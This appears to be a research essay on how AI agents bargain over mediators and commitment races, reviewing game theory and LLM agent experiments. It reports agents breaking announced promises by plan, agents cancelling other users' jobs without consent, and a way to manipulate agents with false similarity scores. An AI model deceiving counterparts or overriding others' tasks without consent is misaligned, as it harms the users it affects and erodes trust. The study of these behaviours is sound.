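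Soto agreed that the game was only an illustration and that most superintelligences wouldn't literally play it. Conceivably, most would follow Yudkowsky's approach, but Soto wanted a reason to think this likely. The intuition that a policy should never reward an opponent's sophistication is itself a higher-level idea of fairness, and agents with different early beliefs might not share it. Soto also asked what would select for it, within a mind or through competition between agents. A new superintelligence might believe that most others were simulating it and adapting to it, and so decide to be stubborn.

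Soto also argued the reverse of Yudkowsky's remark: an agent refusing a bad offer loses the money too, and may have missed a chance to be aggressive towards others that would have given in. Soto found these considerations less compelling than Yudkowsky's, but saw no reason to assume that most superintelligences would agree.

The exchange ended without an answer to Soto's question. Yudkowsky described how an agent could avoid rewarding escalation, but refusing anything below $9 is itself an extreme demand. That demand does no harm if the agent can reliably tell who is playing for the higher level. But if two sincere agents with different standards each mistook the other for such a player, both would demand $9 and get nothing.

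DiGiovanni made a similar point about Kokotajlo's rule against being exploited, arguing that a would-be exploiter could adopt its own firm rule against compromise. The exploiter may even avoid revising its beliefs about how others will respond, for fear that this would weaken its position. DiGiovanni doesn't think such an agent is obviously stupid, because it expected to benefit when it made its commitment.

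Kokotajlo replied that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit, and this holds in the computing example. If Bob refuses and Alice still won't compromise, she gets no hours, so she hasn't exploited him. But Bob gets no hours either, which was DiGiovanni's concern.

Kokotajlo accepts that protective and exploitative commitments are symmetric. He suspects that various asymmetries favour fair and cooperative agents, but is far from confident that they are strong enough to solve the problem. DiGiovanni suggests one such asymmetry, which is that an agent would probably need values that are extreme by human standards, and little to lose, before it would commit to hurting others at its own expense. But DiGiovanni adds that nobody knows what misaligned AIs might prefer.

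That asymmetry helps less when the disagreement is sincere. Alice can insist on Kalai-Smorodinsky without having extreme values if she finds the argument about the scheduler convincing and is unwilling to give up a principle just because someone else has a different one.

### Bargaining over bargaining solutions

In economics, meta-bargaining is the theory of what happens when the parties favour different solutions. It began with van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, whose procedure resolves clashes by repeatedly discarding every outcome that would give a player more than that player asked for. The computing example shows why this procedure favours the Nash solution.

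Suppose Alice declares Kalai-Smorodinsky and Bob declares Nash. In the first round, she claims 66.7 hours and he claims 50. The procedure then discards every outcome that gives her more than 66.7. This lowers her maximum from 100 to 66.7 but leaves his at 50, so Kalai-Smorodinsky now gives her only 57.1. The next round caps her at 57.1, and her claim falls again.

| Round | Alice's claim under Kalai-Smorodinsky | Bob's claim under Nash |
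|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 50 |
| 3 | 53.3 | 50 |
| 4 | 51.6 | 50 |
| Limit | 50 | 50 |

Alice's claim shrinks because her solution depends on the most she could get, which the procedure keeps reducing. Bob's claim doesn't change, because the even split survives every cut and contraction independence requires him to keep choosing it. If both declare Kalai-Smorodinsky, Bob can gain 16.7 hours by switching to Nash, but if both declare Nash, Alice can't gain by switching to Kalai-Smorodinsky.

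Van Damme allowed only solutions that satisfy efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and risk sensitivity. Risk sensitivity roughly means that a player is never worse off when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) lets any number of players declare any solution, and the outcome is still the Nash solution.

But Alice could object that van Damme's procedure favours Bob. It works by removing options, and Nash is the solution that stays the same when options nobody chose are removed. The economist Youngsub Chun modified the procedure so that only Kalai-Smorodinsky wins. Chun's version could produce wasteful outcomes, and *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai--Smorodinsky solution* (2003) repairs some of its defects without changing the winner. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies van Damme's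 procedure differently, so that the winner is the egalitarian solution, which gives both sides equal gains. In the computing example that means 50 hours each, but in general equal gains require a way to compare one side's gains with the other's.

Averaging the two proposals might seem fairer, but it gives each agent a reason to exaggerate. If Alice proposed 66.7 to 33.3 and Bob proposed 50 each, she would get 58.3 hours and he would get 41.7. But if Bob sincerely proposed 50 each, Alice could get 75 by claiming all 100 hours. Naeve-Steinweg (1997) shows in *The Averaging Mechanism* that under a step-by-step version of this procedure, each agent does best to claim everything, whatever the other does.

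In the example, Alice would propose 100 hours for herself and none for Bob, while he would propose 50 for himself and none for her. The average gives her 50 and him 25, which leaves 25 hours to divide. Each then claims all 25, and averaging again gives her 62.5 and him 37.5. This result is the discrete Raiffa solution. Neither agent would therefore have any reason to state its principle honestly, although the procedure is meant to reconcile the two principles.

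Another approach is to raise what the parties would get from disagreement, step by step, until nothing is left to divide. Anbarci and Yi (1992) analyse such a procedure in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*. In the example, one could guarantee each agent the smaller of the two mediators' awards to it, which is 50 hours for Alice and 33.3 for Bob. Both solutions would then split the remaining 16.7 hours evenly, giving Alice 58.3 and Bob 41.7.

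The same procedure can favour different solutions depending on its details. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) study a mechanism in which players can revise their claims to reach a compromise or pursue them in a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The outcome is the Nash solution if players can't revise their claims, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they can make every revision. If this carries over to AI agents, Bob would want irrevocable commitments and Alice would want flexible ones.

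| Procedure | Winning solution | Alice's hours | Bob's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Damme's removal of options | Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Chun's modification | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Step-by-step averaging | Discrete Raiffa | 62.5 | 37.5 |
| Claims with no revisions | Nash | 50 | 50 |
| Claims with every revision | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 66.7 | 33.3 |

Alice and Bob would therefore have a reason to fight over the procedure, so meta-bargaining theory doesn't end the regress. It does narrow the dispute, since every procedure in the table gives Alice between 50 and 66.7 hours. An agent that insisted on 90 hours would have trouble finding a principle to justify it.

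### Reasons agents might still converge

Yudkowsky's optimism comes partly from an earlier puzzle. According to standard game theory, two perfectly rational agents who fully understand each other must both defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He suspected that they would find something better, and developed his own decision theory to look for it. He recommends the same suspicion of the idea that whoever commits first must win.

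One commenter replied that the Prisoner's Dilemma is an unusually easy case because its symmetry makes mutual cooperation the obvious outcome to coordinate on. Even in that game, a program could use a biased coin to insist on an outcome barely better for the other side than mutual defection. Asymmetric games have several outcomes that look fair. The commenter also thought there was a substantial chance that superintelligent agents would never converge on one decision procedure, since well-informed people still disagree about the basics.

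Agents might instead settle on a focal point, an outcome that stands out to both of them. The Nash solution is a plausible one, because quite different models lead to it. Kıbrıs describes two besides van Damme's. In one, players state demands simultaneously, and incompatible demands lead to disagreement with some probability. As that probability approaches 1, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution. In the other, players take turns making offers, and the outcome approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. But Kıbrıs also cites a game by the economist Hervé Moulin that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

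The possibility of appealing to a third party may favour the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) considers players who can distort the bargaining in this way. Neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is stable under these conditions, but Kalai-Smorodinsky seems always to give both players at least as much as the stable outcome does.

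*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) offers a more general reason to expect convergence. Economists have studied bargaining for decades, so they have probably found the most plausible solutions, and other reasoners are more likely to arrive at those than at obscure ones. Alice is therefore less likely to meet an agent with a completely alien idea of fairness. But the paper also discusses two popular candidates for the last axiom, which lead to different solutions, Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky.

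Experiments with people are also inconclusive. Nalebuff cites a 1974 experiment in which participants divided tokens that were worth more to one of them than to the other. Their agreements were closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. In a 1979 experiment, however, eight of nine results were at or near equal gains. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky. People may well use different standards in different situations, and AI agents that learned from them could do the same.

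Shared training could help agents agree more than shared theory could. Two agents built from the same model would probably judge the scheduler argument alike, and even agents from different companies learn from many of the same books and websites. But this gives them a common set of arguments, which Alice and Bob already have. A developer that knew which side its agent would usually be on could also train it to find one argument more persuasive.

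Even partial convergence would be valuable. The table shows what happens if Bob thinks 50 hours each is fair and follows Yudkowsky's rule, while Alice insists on other splits.

| Alice insists on | How often Bob refuses | Alice's average | Bob's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 33% | 50 | 16.7 |
| 66.7 | 25% | 50 | 25 |
| 62.5 | 20% | 50 | 30 |
| 58.3 | 14% | 50 | 35.7 |

Agents whose standards were this close would lose much less than the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example, as long as they followed a measured rule and didn't punish each other. They could lose even less if they had agreed on a fallback that doesn't depend on what either considers fair.

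### Evidence that would help decide

Researchers could give agents from different developers many lopsided disputes like the one over computing time and let them choose the mediator. Each agent would sometimes be in Alice's position and sometimes in Bob's. If agents from every developer chose the same solution in both positions, that would support Yudkowsky's expectation. If they chose Kalai-Smorodinsky as Alice and Nash as Bob, they would be choosing mostly out of self-interest, whatever principles they cited. If each agent was consistent but the agents differed from one another, they would be in the same situation as Kokotajlo's two AIs.

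If the agents chose a mediator before learning their positions, their agreement would prove little, because each could expect 50 hours on average under either mediator. A better test would be whether they kept to the agreement after learning their positions, when one of them could gain 16.7 hours by changing its mind.

Researchers could also compare agents of different capability. Yudkowsky expects such disagreements to disappear once agents are smart enough. If he is right, agreement should rise with capability, even when developers tell their agents to win as much as they can. Soto's view would gain support if highly capable agents understood each other's arguments, had plenty of time to discuss them, and still insisted on different mediators.

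## What experiments with AI agents show

In experiments, AI agents have designed mediators, voted on them and decided whether to use them. No published experiment seems to have let agents commit beforehand to rules about which mediators they would accept, so the evidence on commitment races over the choice of mediator is indirect.

### Agents that choose their own mediator

The closest experiment comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Developers have since released more capable models. The six played four games in which cooperation benefits everyone but each player is tempted to defect:

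- the Prisoner's Dilemma
- a three-player game about contributing to a shared pot
- the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns

In the mediation version, each agent first proposed a mediator by stating which move the mediator would make for its clients, depending on how many players delegated. The agents then held an approval vote, in which each could approve any number of proposals. The proposal with the most approvals won, and a random draw settled ties. Finally, each agent either delegated to the winning mediator or played for itself. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own points.

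The researchers compared mediation with three other ways of encouraging cooperation: having agents play the same partner repeatedly, showing them a new partner's record, and letting them sign a contract to pay each other depending on their moves. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others.

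| Mechanism | Average over all match-ups | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Partner's record (better version) | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Mediation worked best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the average was 0.83, and worst in the three-player game, where it was 0.47. With mediation, Claude and the two Gemini versions averaged about 0.86, while GPT-4o averaged 0.24.

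Most of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. A mediator fails this test if, for example, it cooperates when only one player delegates to it. The success rate was 80 to 89 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, and about 22 percent lower in the Traveler's Dilemma and the three-player game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these harder games, as did Qwen's in the Traveler's Dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the three-player game.

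The agents usually agreed on a proposal too. In every game except the three-player one, at least one mediator won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. The agents delegated less reliably, because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move and then randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". Much of the shortfall therefore came from weaker models' mistakes, which would explain why it disappeared once stronger models replaced them.

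### Why the vote went smoothly

The agents had little reason to fight over the choice of mediator, because no mediator could favour one side. The rules required a mediator to make the same move for all its clients, and with these payoffs, players who make the same move get equal amounts. An agent could propose a bad mediator, but not one that would give it 70 units and its rival 30.

Tewolde and colleagues chose the voting rule, and no agent could reject it or bind itself before the vote. Agents outside a laboratory would have to settle on a rule themselves. The researchers left out the option of committing first because it can't produce cooperation in these games, where defecting is better whatever the other side does. But in the acceptance game, the best move depends on what the other side has done.

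Suppose Alice and Bob used this voting procedure in the acceptance game, and each approved only the mediator that would award it 70 units. The votes would tie, and a random draw would pick one of the two mediators. The loser would still delegate, because 30 units is better than the 10 it would get from conflict. Each agent would get 50 units on average and no units would be wasted, so the procedure works well even when each mediator favors one side.

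Suppose Alice binds herself before the vote to delegate only to her favourite. If Bob knows, he approves it as well, since any other winner would leave him with 10. Alice then gets 70. If he doesn't know and votes as before, his favourite wins half the time and Alice refuses it, so she averages 40 and he averages 20. *CoopEval* doesn't test commitments like this.

Its simulated selection has the same limitation. Mediation reached a perfect score partly because none of the six models was a committed holdout. The simulation can't show whether holdouts would have spread, since it can only change the shares of models already in the population.

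Theory doesn't guarantee a good result either. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if some outcome is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game, the players can reach it in equilibrium by proposing and voting on mediators. In the proof, every player proposes the same mediator and strictly refuses to approve or delegate to any other. The proof works for any mediator that improves on the original equilibrium, so if there are several, it doesn't determine which one the players will choose. Tewolde and colleagues also point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium.

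### One agent for everyone

Another way to estimate a mediator's value is to compare one agent serving several people with a team in which each person has their own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) did this in 77 scenarios with up to five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. The single agent, or coordinator, received every user's request. Each agent in a team received its own user's request, and in the main version the agents could message one another.

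In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30 percent as a team of agents, and 7 percent as a team whose agents couldn't communicate. When agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as teams did. The gap between coordinator and teams was smaller when agents merged code changes before a deadline. It nearly vanished for some models when agents booked urgent clinic appointments and each patient gave all the relevant facts at once.

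These gaps suggest that agents could gain a lot by accepting a common mediator. But few of the failures looked like hard bargaining. In the computing setting, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. In the group bookings, agents often placed the order before a message about the special request reached them.

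Better procedures closed much of the gap without a coordinator. Adding a team leader helped in the computing setting at every team size, even when the leader could only give advice. In the clinic, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5's team from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. Agents that each serve a different person can therefore do well if someone gives them a shared procedure.

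Some users in the study might have wanted to turn down the coordinator, but nobody could. Paliskara and colleagues scored the computing setting by the total value of the finished jobs, so a user with low-priority work could lose out even when the coordinator scored well. The teams showed a similar conflict, with GPT and Qwen agents cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

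### Whether models reason like updateless agents

The claim that updateless agents would not race is hard to test, because most experiments on models' decision theories test something slightly different. They compare causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, with evidential decision theory, which also counts what the choice is evidence of. An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a near-copy of itself has no causal reason to cooperate, but it has an evidential one, since its cooperation suggests that the copy will cooperate too.

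Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similar they were to the other player. With no mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and in its reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence.

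Evidential reasoning could help in a race where agents can't see each other's commitments. Suppose Bob thinks Alice will make the same choice as he does with probability *b*. In the acceptance game, holding out has an expected payoff of 10*b* + 70(1 − *b*) for him, while accepting any mediator has an expected payoff of 50*b* + 30(1 − *b*). Accepting is better whenever *b* is above one half. Two agents built from the same model might well reason this way and avoid a collision.

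But once Bob has seen Alice's commitment, his choice is no longer evidence about hers. An evidential agent would then take the 30 units, as a causal one would, and only an updateless agent might refuse.

Existing results provide little evidence about that difference. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory. In a forum comment, Emery Cooper went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. Cooper set aside those that also measured something else, which left 17. By Cooper's count, ordinary evidential theory and its updateless version agree on 13 and differ on only two. A trend towards evidential answers is therefore weak evidence that models would stand firm against a visible holdout.

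The similarity experiment also revealed a way to manipulate agents. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the score even when it supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Alice could exploit this by persuading Bob that they think alike, so that he accepts any mediator, and then holding out herself.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Agents might also avoid a race by showing each other their code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models understand such code. They showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would always cooperate with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 percent of the time, and replacing every name in the code with a random string made little difference.

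If Bob could tell genuine refusals from bluffs that reliably, and half of all claimed refusals were genuine, he would be 88 percent sure that a refusal that passed his check was genuine. By the earlier formula, Alice could then hold out for about 85 of the 100 units. Good code reading can therefore help agents that hold out as well as agents that cooperate.

Models were significantly worse at judging programs that made random choices. This is a problem for Yudkowsky's rule of randomly refusing unfair terms, which deters a rival only if the rival can tell how often the agent will refuse.

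Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. Each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing the next, and the programs themselves could read each other while playing. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but didn't substantially outscore them.

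A judging model classified only 9.9 percent of the programs written after the first round as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The agents nearly always adapted to what they had read, as assumed in the argument for a meta-level race. However, they could rewrite their programs every round, so an agent that expected its opponent to adapt couldn't exploit this by locking in a demand.

Under simulated selection in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents that simply maximised their payoff replaced both.

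AI systems can also prove how programs will interact. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves the outcome of every pairing in a library of eight programs. The researchers wrote some of the proofs by hand, and an AI agent built on Claude models produced the others, using the proof checker Lean. An agent would need proofs like these if its program demands everything whenever it can prove that its rival will yield. Proving how eight known programs interact is much easier than proving how two large models that rewrite themselves will interact.

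### Agents that announce their moves

Other experiments let agents announce what they will do before they act, without binding them to it. Shi and colleagues separated each agent's private plan, public announcement and final move in six repeated games. Agents that broke their word had usually planned to. Where deception was most common, more than 90 percent of the broken announcements were planned. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break almost all of them in another, so an agent's honesty in one kind of dispute may be a poor guide to its honesty in a different kind.

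*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) likewise found that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest. These experiments can't show how Bob would respond if software made it impossible for Alice to accept his mediator.

### A direct test of the race

Researchers could test this by adding binding commitments to a design like *CoopEval*'s. Two agents would play the acceptance game with the same three mediators and conflict payoffs. Before choosing a mediator, an agent could bind itself to any acceptance rule it wrote. The software would enforce the rule by removing the option to accept any mediator the rule excluded. The instructions shouldn't suggest holding out, since the experiment would partly test whether agents think of it themselves.

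The researchers would vary what the agents can do and see:

| Version | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| No commitments | How often agents hold out anyway |
| Commitments that the other agent can't see | Whether agents bind themselves when it can't influence anyone |
| One agent commits and the other sees it | How often the second agent gives way |
| Both can commit, and news arrives after a delay | How early agents commit and how often they collide |
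| The same, with only the 50–50 mediator | Whether the race depends on lopsided mediators |
| Announcements that may be bluffs | How much verification matters |

The third version would provide the clearest result. According to a theorem described in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a player that can visibly commit first should do at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game. But this assumes that the second player chooses its best response to the commitment. If the second agent accepts with probability *a*, holding out for 70 yields an average of 10 + 60*a*, which is more than 50 only if *a* is above two thirds. An acceptance rate well above that would support the argument for a race, and one below it would mean that holding out early doesn't benefit a player against these agents.

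The fourth version needs some way to show that agents are committing too early. Suppose the game has ten steps, and at the sixth both agents learn whether conflict would give them 10 units each or 35, with equal chances. If it's 35, Bob will refuse a mediator that awards him 30. An agent certain of committing first would average 60 by waiting for this news, because it could hold out for that mediator if conflict would give 10 and take the even split otherwise. It would average 52.5 by holding out from the start. Agents that commit in the first few steps would therefore be giving up valuable information to avoid committing second.

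A further test could look for updateless behaviour. Researchers would repeatedly show an agent a rival that has just committed to holding out, and record whether the agent usually gives way. They would then tell it truthfully that 30 percent of its rivals always hold out, and that the rest have seen its record and hold out only if it usually gives way. An agent that always gives way would get 30 units, while one that always refuses would average 38. But once the agent meets a holdout, giving way would be worth 30 and refusing only 10. An agent that understood all this and refused anyway would be acting as an updateless agent should.

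The whole experiment is feasible. With five models there are 25 ordered pairings, so 200 encounters per pairing in each of the six versions would require 30,000 encounters and at least 60,000 decisions. *CoopEval* involved more than 50,000 decisions. Two hundred encounters would be enough to distinguish an acceptance rate of 80 percent from the critical rate of two thirds.

Models may recognise a textbook game and repeat the textbook answer, so some encounters should look like ordinary work. The shared computing budget in *Worse Together* would suit this. Each user's agent could choose among several schedulers that favour different kinds of job, and commit in advance to rejecting some.
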